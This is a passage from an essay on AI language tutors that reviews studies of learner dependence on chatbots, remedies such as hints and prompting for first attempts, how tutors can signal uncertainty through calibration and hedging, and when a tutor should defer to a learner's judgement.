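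Learners may also stop testing their own guesses about the language. Merrill Swain, who studied French immersion pupils in Canada, argued that speaking and writing help people learn partly by making them commit to a guess and see whether it works. A learner of Spanish who chooses *por* and hears that it should be *para* discovers a mistake in their idea of the rule. If they ask a chatbot for the whole sentence instead, they get the right word but don't find out which one they would have chosen. In Tomasello and Herron's experiment, students of French learned exceptions better when they first guessed wrong and then discovered the mistake.

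A chatbot can also help learners avoid difficult structures. Jacquelyn Schachter (1974) found that Chinese and Japanese speakers made fewer errors in English relative clauses than Persian and Arabic speakers, but used far fewer of these clauses. Before chatbots, a reader could notice that such clauses were missing from an essay. Now a learner can write two short sentences and have a chatbot join them with *whose*, so the essay contains a structure the learner has never tried to use.

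Finally, learners may mistake the chatbot's fluency for their own and stop practising too early. Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2015) found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated themselves better able to explain unrelated things. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied a new topic with AI rated their knowledge no higher than students without it, although the AI group scored higher on a test.

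All four mechanisms depend on how the learner uses the tutor. A chatbot can just as easily ask the learner for the Swahili word, or have the learner choose between *por* and *para* before it answers.

### Experiments with language learners

Few experiments have tested how language learners perform without help some weeks after practising with a model. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* (Aldamen, Alawneh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 students of English in six academic writing classes at a Jordanian university. Some classes did not use ChatGPT, some used it in the usual way, and others used a restricted version that made students state a claim first, asked for reasons and counterexamples, and left the final wording to them. All the students wrote essays without AI before the teaching, after it and again four weeks later.

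Between the start and the last essay, students without ChatGPT gained 0.88 points on a 20-point scale, those who used standard ChatGPT gained 1.75, and those who used the restricted version gained 3.18. Even the standard ChatGPT users gained 0.87 points more than students without it, so by this measure they showed no dependence.

The result is encouraging but has two weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so a better teacher or a livelier class could account for part of the difference. The restricted version had also coached its students in arguing about the ethics of AI, which was the essay topic. The scores covered argument quality as well as English, so they don't show whether anyone's grammar improved.

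A larger trial also found gains in unaided English. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank after-school program in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Secondary students, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept the students on task and provided an opening prompt instructing Copilot to act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers.

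A lottery decided which of the interested students got a place. On a pencil-and-paper English test at the end, the winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the students who missed out. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered more than the program had taught.

The program evidently didn't harm the students' unaided English, but the trial can't show whether other practice, such as the same hours with a teacher and a textbook, would have helped more. Students who lost the lottery had only their normal classes, so the researchers compared up to 18 hours of supervised practice with no extra practice. Only 64% of the lottery winners and 50% of the others took the final test. If the absent students differed between the groups, the estimate of the program's effect could be too high or too low.

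#### What Korean pupils remembered

Averages can hide large differences between learners. In *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2026), Myung, Jin and colleagues gave 157 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a South Korean middle school a chat-based aid for two English writing assignments, each lasting about three weeks. The aid offered step-by-step guidance instead of direct answers, and ran on GPT-4 Turbo in spring 2024 and on GPT-4o mini in the fall. Two to three weeks after writing with the aid, the pupils wrote an essay on the same topic without help from AI or the teacher.

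In the fall, the pupils who agreed to share their data built 632 sentences with the aid, and 309 of these reappeared word for word in the unaided essays. Pupils who scored high on the unaided essay correctly reused 65.8% of their aided sentences, compared with 37.8% for middle scorers and 14.0% for low scorers. Yet 86% of the low scorers' aided sentences were grammatical, so the aided work gave little sign of how little these pupils would remember. Their teacher also noticed that pupils who rarely asked questions now asked even fewer, which made it harder to see what they found difficult.

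These figures don't show that the aid made weaker pupils dependent. The researchers grouped the pupils by their scores on the same unaided essay, and pupils who remember more good sentences will score higher on it. Every class had the aid, so there is no way to know how many sentences the low scorers would have remembered if they had worked them out with a dictionary. Reusing a sentence on the same topic is also better evidence that a pupil remembers it than that the pupil can write a new one.

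Myung and colleagues sorted the messages of 15 pupils by type. Requests to write all or part of a sentence made up 23% of the low scorers' messages. High scorers more often asked for the translation of a single word, which left them to build the sentence themselves. This fits the idea that pupils learn less when the tutor writes their sentences, but the difference could also arise because weaker pupils need more help to begin with.

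#### Better essays without more knowledge

Hossain and Nawmi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) as evidence of "metacognitive laziness", in which learners leave the planning and checking of their work to AI. Its 117 participants were university students who spoke English as a second language. They spent two hours reading about AI in education and writing an essay in English, then an hour revising it. For the revision, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned each student to work with GPT-4, a human writing expert, a set of automatic checking tools or no help.

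The GPT-4 group's essays improved about two points more than those of any other group. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of what they had learned about AI in education, or on another about AI in healthcare. Some students also copied GPT-4's sentences into their essays, although the researchers had told the model to give only advice.

The experiment leaves open whether the students' English got better or worse, because both tests were on AI rather than English and nobody wrote a second English essay without help. The GPT-4 group also did no worse than the others on the tests. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat an aided essay as proof of learning.

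### Evidence from other subjects

None of these experiments showed that language learners had become worse at English than a comparison group. The best-known experiment that did find such harm was in school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practice problems. Some students had a plain chat version of GPT-4, others had a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

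During practice, students using plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those using books, and students using the hint version scored 127% higher. On the later exam, which students took without AI, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the book group, and the hint group did about as well as the book group. The plain GPT-4 group's result is a case of dependence, because those students would have done better on the exam if they had practised with their books.

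Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed to use AI did better on average when later tested without it. In spring 2025, they gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the computer rooms could use AI and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students. A week later they still led by 3.9 points, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

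Contractor and Reyes then read the students' conversations to see whether they had used ChatGPT mainly as a tutor, to do the writing, or both. The table shows how each group differed, in standard deviations, from students who weren't allowed AI.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it as a tutor | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
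| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This group was only 9% of the AI users, or about six people, and because students chose how to use ChatGPT, those six may have cared less about the topic from the start. The more reliable finding is that students allowed to use AI as they liked did not learn less on average.

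The two experiments probably reached different results partly because of what the students had to learn. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain well. Solving mathematics problems takes practice, and a student who copies the solution gets none. Language learning involves both concepts and practice. A chatbot's explanation may be enough to teach a student what *despite* means, but using verb endings correctly in conversation requires a lot of practice.

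Contractor and Reyes also gave both groups the same amount of time, whereas AI often shortens the work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 people. Those with AI spent 5.9 minutes on the third task, and those without it spent 11.4. The AI group then scored lower on a quiz about the work (0.41 against 0.53), and the gap was the same 48 hours later. By then, 12 of the 29 people who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the other 26. Some of this loss may come from spending less time on the code, and a language learner who used the saved time for more practice might avoid that part.

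Records from ordinary study suggest that the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used supervised tests, taken without AI, to compare students' performance on mathematics questions that AI could easily answer with their performance on questions that it could not. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the odds of a correct answer to the first kind of question fell by 25% relative to the second. The paper attributes this to students having AI do their practice problems. That is plausible, but anything else that affected learning for one kind of question more than the other could have the same effect.

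AI that comments on students' own mistakes may carry less risk of dependence. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) with 248 programming students, some of whom received explanations of their error messages from GPT-4o. On a later test without these explanations, that group scored about the same as the other students but finished in 27 minutes instead of 33. A language tutor that comments on a learner's own draft is more like GPT-4o in this trial than like a chatbot that solves the whole problem.

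Researchers have not shown any of these effects for language learning. Most of the evidence, in languages and other subjects, comes from GPT-4 and closely related models, which are now several generations old. A newer model can give better explanations but can also do more of the learner's work, so it could make dependence less or more likely.

### What learners report about themselves

Students' own accounts of their AI use are mostly reassuring. Hossain and Nawmi developed a 20-item questionnaire and tested it on 382 American undergraduates. Among other things, it distinguishes strategic reliance, in which students plan their use of AI and judge its output, from dependent reliance, in which they hand over the whole writing task. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), students averaged 4.33 for strategic reliance and 2.64 for dependent reliance.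 A student had to average at least 5 on a type to count as having adopted it.

Records of what students do are less reassuring. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed the chats and code edits of 79 college students in a web programming course, rating how actively the students asked for help and how actively they used the replies. The most reliant pattern, in which students might ask for a complete solution and paste it in, accounted for 44% of the interactions. Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they had already mastered the material. The questionnaire covered different students doing a different kind of work, so the contrast doesn't prove that students misreport their habits.

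Contractor and Reyes have questionnaire answers and chat records for the same students. In the questionnaire, 46% said they had used AI to explain concepts, but the chat records showed that 56% had. For drafting text, the figures were 17% and 29%. Students underreported both uses, but the gap was proportionally larger for drafting, perhaps because it is more embarrassing to admit.

Younger pupils may be more open about their dependence on language models. Terzimehić and colleagues describe a survey of 395 students in which about two thirds of those aged 13 to 16 used language models, but only 20% revised what the models wrote. Among older students, as many as half did.

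People also misjudge how much AI helps them learn. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who were not allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9. Students who were allowed to use it guessed 3.0. Trying AI under test conditions may correct people's expectations, but most language learners never do so.

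Questionnaires can't measure dependence, even when learners answer honestly, because learners don't know how well they would write if they had practised differently. A learner who agrees with "I couldn't have written this without AI" may be a beginner who couldn't have written it before using AI either. Questionnaires are more useful for finding habits that could lead to dependence, such as pasting text without reading it.

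### Hints, first attempts and withdrawal of help

The most common remedy is for the tutor to give hints before answers. In the Turkish experiment, this removed the harm caused by plain GPT-4, but students with hints still did no better on the exam than those with books. Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments that used instructions, prompts or restrictions to make learners do more of the work while using the same AI tool. In four of them, these learners later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher than those who used the tool freely. The other two found no clear benefit.

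*Beyond Access* (2026) reports similar but less certain results from a statistics course. Students with guided AI did no better during practice than students with unrestricted AI or none. On the last unaided quiz, they scored 23 points higher than students without AI and 16 points higher than those with unrestricted AI. On the final exam, they led both groups by about 14 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero.

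Hints can also fail. In the Korean study, high scorers showed confusion or annoyance about 4 times in a writing session, compared with about 12 times for middle and low scorers. Weaker pupils often replied "I don't know" to one hint after another, and they had less time to work anything out as the lesson neared its end. Myung and colleagues conclude that withholding answers can discourage these pupils and make them more reliant on the aid.

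The hints did not always suit the question. One strong pupil asked for an English word and became confused when the aid gave an indirect hint. A hint can help learners recall a word only if they already partly know it. When a word is new to the learner, the tutor should probably supply it, then ask the learner to use it in a sentence and recall it later.

The second remedy is to require an attempt before giving help. The restricted ChatGPT in Jordan asked for the student's claim before offering anything, and its students made the largest gains. But it also asked for counterexamples and refused to write paragraphs, so the gains may not have come from the first attempt. *The Effects of Immediate Versus Delayed Timing of AI Support* reports an experiment that varied only the timing of help with reading in English. Learners who received AI explanations later did best on the reading test that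 followed, those who received them at once came second, and those without AI came last. The researchers did not test why, but the order is consistent with explanations being more useful after learners have tried to understand the text.

Asking for an attempt takes little effort and shows the tutor what the learner already knows. But with a complete beginner, the attempt could be as small as choosing between two verb forms, because asking someone who knows fifty words of Korean to draft a letter first would only waste time.

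Gradually withdrawing help is the least tested of these remedies in language learning, and none of the language experiments described above tried it with an AI tutor. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues (2002) gave students worked examples in physics and probability that left out more steps each time. These students did better on similar new problems than students who alternated between complete examples and problems with no steps filled in.

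A language tutor could reduce its help gradually. At first it might correct *she go* to *she goes*, later only underline *go*, and later still say only that the paragraph contains one verb error. If the learner starts missing the error again, the tutor can go back a step. This only works if the learner cooperates, because someone who gets an underline from one chatbot can paste the sentence into another to get the correction.

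### When the tool is always at hand

One can object that unaided ability matters less than these experiments assume. The Italian engineer will have a chatbot at work tomorrow and probably for the rest of their career. Few people worry that they spell worse without a spellchecker. A pen-and-paper test would measure a skill the engineer's job never requires.

The objection is reasonable for people who want a good text more than they want to learn the language. Someone who writes one cover letter in Dutch gains little from mastering Dutch word order. The objection also applies to a researcher who uses a chatbot to polish English articles and reads English easily enough to reject changes that alter the meaning.

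Learners who know less of the language find it harder to check a tutor's text. A tutor's correction can change a sentence about students who are still thinking about the beach into one about students stuck at university, and a learner has to understand both sentences to notice. If dependence also weakens a learner's reading and grammar, it makes them worse at checking the tool that is supposed to make up for the loss. Prior knowledge may also help people benefit more from a tutor, since students in the Nigerian program with better earlier grades gained more from it.

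The objection is much weaker for people who want to speak. Live translation can get a traveler through a hotel check-in, but a person who wants to joke with their partner's family at dinner has to find the words in a second or two. A nurse talking to a frightened patient can't stop to consult a chatbot after every sentence. Unaided ability also matters to anyone taking a supervised language exam for university admission or citizenship, even if they rely on AI afterwards. Many people study a language because they want to know it, so having a machine produce it for them doesn't meet their goal.

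An aid can sometimes give learners immediate help and also help them learn for later. *ChatLearn* (2026) presents a program for people who chat by text in an L2. It translates what they can't understand or express, as other communication aids do, and also turns those expressions into learning material. People who used it recalled significantly more expressions afterwards. Such an aid would suit the engineer, who could send today's email on time and still need less help with the next one.

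## How a tutor should signal uncertainty

Learners who rely on a tutor need to know which of its answers to check. Most chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. The same warning covers a reliable correction of a missing article and an invented grammar rule, so it doesn't help a learner tell them apart. A more useful signal would depend on what the tutor is unsure of.

### Four kinds of doubt

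A tutor can be unsure what the learner meant, what the rule is, whether speakers agree, or whether it knows the language well enough to judge, and each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response.

| Doubt about | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's meaning | A Spanish speaker writes *I met the actual director* | Ask: "Do you mean the director now, or the real director?" |
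| The rule | The tutor is sure of *mit zwei Zimmern* but not of the reason for the ending | Give the form and a source for the reason |
| Usage | *Neither the results nor the methodology suggests*, or *suggest* | Describe both usages |
| The tutor's own knowledge | A question about Estonian cases | Admit the limit and suggest a teacher |

Spanish *actual* means "current", so when a Spanish speaker writes "the actual director" in English, the phrase is wrong if they meant the current director and fine otherwise. Knowing more grammar wouldn't settle which they meant, so the tutor has to ask. Models don't always ask. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on general questions that left out who or what they were about. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but of the 471 replies that attempted an answer, only 5.7% stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52% were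 wrong.

In the German example, the tutor should state the correction plainly and express doubt only about the explanation. A source lets the learner check the reason, but it can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Chatbots also misrepresent and invent sources. The tutor should therefore look up the entry for *mit* and show the relevant line, which is safer than naming a grammar book from memory.

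Uncertainty about how well a tutor knows a language applies to every answer, so repeating it each time would be tiresome. Developers can measure the error rate in advance and report it once. In one test described earlier, 65% of GPT-4o's long explanations of Estonian corrections were accurate. A tutor with that record could open with "About one in three of my explanations of Estonian grammar is wrong." For specialist English, Šekrst and Kovačić similarly want a model to state that it hasn't been set up to judge technical terms. A referral to a teacher is of little use to learners who don't have one, but they may know a native speaker who can at least tell them whether a form is correct.

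### When authorities disagree

One of Šekrst and Kovačić's test sentences was *Neither the results nor the methodology suggests that the hypothesis are correct*. It contains one clear error, because *hypothesis* is singular and needs *is*. The choice between *suggests* and *suggest* is disputed. The verb is *suggests* if it agrees with the nearer noun, *methodology* (proximity agreement), and *suggest* if it agrees with the subject as a whole, which names more than one thing (notional agreement).

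In tests at several temperatures, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, switched between the two forms without mentioning that there was a choice. If a learner submitted the same sentence twice, the model could approve *suggests* the first time and "correct" it the second.

GPT-5.2 chose the form that matches the nearer noun and explained the rule. It added that reversing the nouns would allow a plural verb, as in *Neither the methodology nor the results suggest*. Claude Opus 4.6 considered both forms in its answer before choosing one, and explained the competing rules. Either answer teaches the learner something. GPT-5.2's rule is easier to apply, but a learner who knows only that rule may wrongly "correct" other people's sentences. Each of these two models received the sentence only once, so the example doesn't show how reliably they handle disputed usage.

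A tutor could address the whole sentence briefly: "Change *are* to *is*. Keep *suggests*, which agrees with the nearer noun. Some writers prefer *suggest*, because the subject names more than one thing." The tutor doesn't need to add *maybe*, because it can be certain that usage is divided and can say so as plainly as it corrects *are*.

### What calibration means

A tutor is well calibrated if it is right as often as it sounds. When it claims to be 90% sure, about 90% of those answers should be right. Suppose a tutor makes 100 corrections and states its confidence in each:

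| Stated confidence | Corrections | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The tutor is overconfident when it claims 90% and well calibrated when it claims 60%. Weighting each gap by its share of the corrections gives

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points

Researchers call this average the expected calibration error and usually write it as 0.09, where 0 is perfect.

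Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful signal. This tutor was right 69 times out of 100. If it had claimed to be 69% sure of every correction, its calibration error would have been zero, but the learner wouldn't have known which corrections to check. The signal must also discriminate, so right corrections should come with more confidence than wrong ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. When a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, the right one typically has higher confidence 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence levels for right and wrong answers therefore overlap a lot. In one example with a well-calibrated model, discarding doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded more than half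 of the correct ones.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

Developers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose a model gives *suggests* a probability of 0.7 and *suggest* a probability of 0.2. Ignoring other continuations, its confidence in *suggests* is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. This method takes little computation, but companies often don't release the probabilities of their best models.

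Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "I'm fairly sure". Another method is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, which takes ten times as much computation. Goto and colleagues used this kind of agreement to decide which individual edits to keep.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these methods on 1,000 general-knowledge questions in each of seven languages. It tested 23 versions of open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.11, followed by agreement across ten samples, verbal hedges and stated percentages. The models tended to give round figures such as 75%, and they sometimes stated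 confidence below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among the four options.

The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options and let models write freely. For models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, token probabilities then had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges. Both are very poor, since confidence missed actual accuracy by about half the scale. Terranova and colleagues explain that the probability of a longer answer mostly reflects how fluent the text is. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) kept to multiple-choice questions partly because confidence estimates for open answers are unstable and depend on the method.

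The free-form result matters more for tutoring, because tutors write explanations. A developer could turn a correction into a closed question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the learner's wording and the corrected wording. But models tend to give common phrases higher probabilities, which could make acceptable wording look wrong. Asking the model to rate its confidence in an explanation may not help much either, given the evidence that models have poor access to their own knowledge of grammar.

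Agreement across samples measures consistency, not truth. A model that gives the same false rule ten times out of ten gets a perfect score, while one that alternates between *suggests* and *suggest* gets a low score, even though both forms have defenders. A tutor can't tell from any confidence figure which of the four kinds of doubt caused it, so it still has to work out whether to ask a question, find a source or describe two usages.

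In Terranova and colleagues' tests, training models to follow instructions generally made token probabilities and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. The same training improved the calibration of stated confidence. Larger models were better calibrated, so today's leading commercial models may do better than the ones tested. None of the test questions were about learners' sentences.

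The only sign of uncertainty most learners see is the hedging in a model's answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%) than unhedged ones (40%), so a hedge was a reason to check, but an answer without one could still easily be wrong.

### Calibration outside English

Terranova and colleagues found that models were better calibrated in English than in each of the other six languages, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. Models also answered more accurately in English, but that didn't fully explain the gap in calibration. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) describes earlier studies with similar results. Calibration was worse for languages with little training data and for languages that differ greatly from English in structure. Adding calibration examples in several languages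 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often models were wrong when they sounded almost or completely certain. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of these answers in English and 18% in Mandarin. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 38% in English and 77% in German. Llama answered only 23% of the German questions correctly overall, so its answers in German were wrong about as often when it sounded certain as they were in general.

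A beginner might use Ukrainian to ask about Estonian, and these studies don't show whether calibration depends more on the language of the conversation or on the language being learned. Until someone measures both effects, developers shouldn't assume that a confidence threshold chosen in English will work in other languages.

### How people respond to signals of doubt

Even a well-calibrated signal of uncertainty fails if people misread it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examined the gap between a model's confidence in an answer and users' confidence in it. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to match the model's confidence narrowed the gap and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long grammar explanation may therefore lead learners to trust a doubtful correction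 too much.

A tutor also has to hedge in the right places, on the statements that are likely to be wrong. For a collaborative task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly those AI messages that were wrong. People accepted 34% of these messages, compared with 59% when they had no hedge, and acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. The researchers then placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the flagged wrong messages fell from 57% to 41%, but the test was small and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The clearer result is that people respond sensibly when hedges mark real mistakes.

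More detailed signals aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. People who saw uncertain words highlighted in red agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. A single score for the whole answer didn't change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step of the reasoning also lowered people's confidence, and led them to check less themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

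The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so their level of detail may not be the only reason for the differences. Still, a tutor that colors every doubtful word in a learner's essay to encourage checking could instead increase the learner's trust in its corrections.

People also disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was right.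 Language learners often never learn whether an answer was right, so a misleading label could influence them for longer.

#### Indirect disagreement

People can miss a tutor's disagreement as well as its doubt. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested this with 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. They read chatbot replies to students who had asked for study resources and mentioned a false statement. In some replies, the chatbot said outright that the statement was false. In others, it pushed back indirectly, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification.

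After reading the indirect replies, English and German speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 29% of the time. After an explicit refutation, the figure was still only 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement before indirectly questioning it significantly changed beliefs, so directness may not work equally well everywhere.

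The length of the replies probably accounts for part of this. Replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which expressed disagreement, and participants had to pick out search terms rather than check the statement. A learner who asks whether a sentence is correct will read more attentively, but one who asks for more practice on *explained me* is in much the same position as those participants and could easily miss a correction in the middle of a long reply. It is therefore safest for the tutor to say in the first line that *explained me* is wrong.

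Tutors also use hedges to be polite. "You might want to write *explained the rule to me*" could mean the tutor has doubts or is being tactful. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) found that people sometimes take a word like *possibly* as tact when the news is bad, and then judge the bad news to be more likely. A tutor that uses *might* to soften corrections it is sure of has no clear way to express doubt.

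### Hedges in a second language

Learners often read these signals in a language they have only partly learned, and research on academic English suggests that many would misread them. Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović (2026), in *Learners’ Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse*, gave 91 Serbian agriculture students fifteen English sentences and asked how sure the writer of each one was. Most of the students had elementary or intermediate English. The students correctly judged 73% of the statements expressing certainty, 53% of those expressing probability and 31% of those expressing mere possibility.

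When the students made mistakes, they often took the writer to be more certain than the writer was. More than half read a claim hedged with *potential* as completely certain. For one sentence, over 70% correctly picked out the word or phrase that showed the writer's attitude, but hardly any saw that it expressed only a possibility. Master's students who had studied hedges in class did no better than undergraduates who hadn't, but students with better English did somewhat better.

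Even proficient readers of a second language can interpret hedges according to the habits of their first language. Thirty researchers at a Spanish university, with upper-intermediate English, often missed hedges in English academic texts or thought them evasive (Alonso Alonso, Alonso Alonso and Torrado Mariñas, 2012, *Hedging*). A learner with the same habits might mistake a tutor's honest doubt for a refusal to answer.

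These studies used academic prose, which is harder to read than a chatbot's "I'm not sure". They still suggest that hedges work worst for beginners, who are also least able to spot a tutor's mistakes in other ways.

Expressing doubt in the learner's L1 avoids the comprehension problem, but learners may still interpret the same phrase differently. Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers of seven languages phrases expressing different levels of confidence and asked how likely an AI using each phrase seemed to think its answer was to be right. For a single phrase, people typically gave a range of 22 to 29 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers tended to rate the most certain phrases as less confident. The phrases weren't direct translations of one another, so some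 of the differences may come from the wording.

Rathi and colleagues tested fluent bilinguals in both of their languages. They showed them hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Japanese–English bilinguals relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but readers discounted those hedges, so the extra hedging didn't protect them. A tutor that translates its English hedges may therefore convey a different level of doubt in another language.

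### The case against frequent hedging

If doubt is so easy to misread, a tutor might do better to hedge very little, because models are poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The model that cut its errors from 25% to 5% had to discard more than half of its valid answers to do so. If a tutor with the same ability made 100 corrections and attached warnings instead of discarding answers, it would have to put warnings on at least 38 right corrections to cover 23 of the 25 wrong ones. Learners would see more than 60 warnings, most of them on right corrections, and would soon ignore them.

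A tutor that often expresses doubt could also lose learners' trust, or make them trust themselves less, as the whole-answer scores did in the medical experiment. And many warnings don't help learners decide what to do. A beginner who reads that a verb form "may not be appropriate in all contexts" can't tell whether to use it in the next sentence.

These are good objections to attaching a vague hedge to every answer, but they don't justify hiding doubt altogether. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who said that low confidence in a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, whereas high confidence in a wrong one would seriously damage their trust. The group was small and was imagining the situation, but its reaction suggests that false certainty can damage trust more than an unnecessary warning does.

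A tutor should express doubt only when the doubt could change what the learner does. It should name the word or rule in question and offer a next step. "I'm not sure about the ending of *Zimmern*" is specific but leaves the learner stuck. A more useful version is "The ending of *Zimmern* is right, but I'm not sure why. Look up which case follows *mit*." For a beginner, the tutor could find the entry itself and show a simple example.

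The experiment with precisely placed hedges supports this approach, though it didn't involve language learners. But a tutor that rarely signals doubt will leave many of its mistakes unmarked, and learners may assume that any unmarked answer is correct. Rathi and colleagues note earlier research in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers that sounded certain. A tutor that rarely expresses doubt should therefore also tell learners how often its unmarked answers are wrong, as in the notice about Estonian.

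### One correction rewritten for two learners

Suppose a learner writes *The team are playing well*, and the tutor replies, "Incorrect. *Team* is singular, so the verb must be *is*." The reply presents an American preference as a rule of English. The tutor needs to say that usage varies, but how much it should explain depends on the learner.

For a beginner, the tutor could write: "Your sentence is correct in British English. Americans usually say *The team is playing well*. If you don't know which to use, choose *is*. It is correct in both." The sentences are short and contain no *might* or *possibly* for the learner to misread. The last two sentences give the learner a safe choice without calling the original wrong.

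If an advanced learner writes *the team are* in an article for an American magazine, the tutor could reply: "American editors will expect *is* here. In British English both forms are correct, and *are* draws attention to the players as individuals. I don't know this magazine's rules for words like *team* and *committee*, so I'd check its style guide before changing the others." This reply is clear about American usage, explains what the British plural can express, and limits the tutor's doubt to the magazine's own rules, which the writer can look up.

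## When a tutor should defer to the learner

A tutor defers to a learner when it lets the learner's judgement settle a question. Suppose a learner writes *I lived in Rome for three years*, and the tutor changes *lived* to *have lived*. The learner replies that they moved away in 2019. The tutor should restore *lived*, because *have lived* would normally mean that the learner is still there, and the learner knows where they live.

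Deference can resemble capitulation, since in both cases the tutor takes back a change after an objection. The difference is whether the learner's word is good evidence on the point in dispute. It is excellent evidence about where the learner lives, but a learner who only insists that *explained me* is correct has given no evidence about English. The tutor can word that correction politely but should not withdraw it. A tutor can also change its mind for another good reason, such as a dictionary entry the learner quotes, which would settle the question whoever quoted it.

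### Who settles which question

| Question | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| What did the learner mean? | The learner |
| What is the learner studying for? | The learner |
| Which variety should the learner aim for? | The learner, within the limits of any exam, course or job |
| When and how should the tutor correct? | Largely the learner |
| What do speakers of that variety accept? | Evidence of usage, such as dictionaries, grammars and collections of real texts |

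A learner can choose to study British English but can't decide what is acceptable in it. The learner's goals determine which errors are worth spending time on, so someone learning Portuguese to talk to neighbours in Porto can ignore the conventions of business letters. Learners have less authority over how the tutor corrects them, because they can be wrong about what helps them learn.

### Asking what the learner meant

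A tutor should defer to the learner on meaning because the right correction depends on what the learner meant, and the learner knows this better than the tutor does. When the meaning is unclear, the tutor should ask.

Some corrections are the same whatever the learner meant. *She go to work by bus every day* needs *goes*, and asking would waste time. But *I stopped to smoke* is right if the learner took a cigarette break and wrong if they gave up cigarettes. A tutor can work out the likely meanings and the correction each would need, and ask only if the corrections differ.

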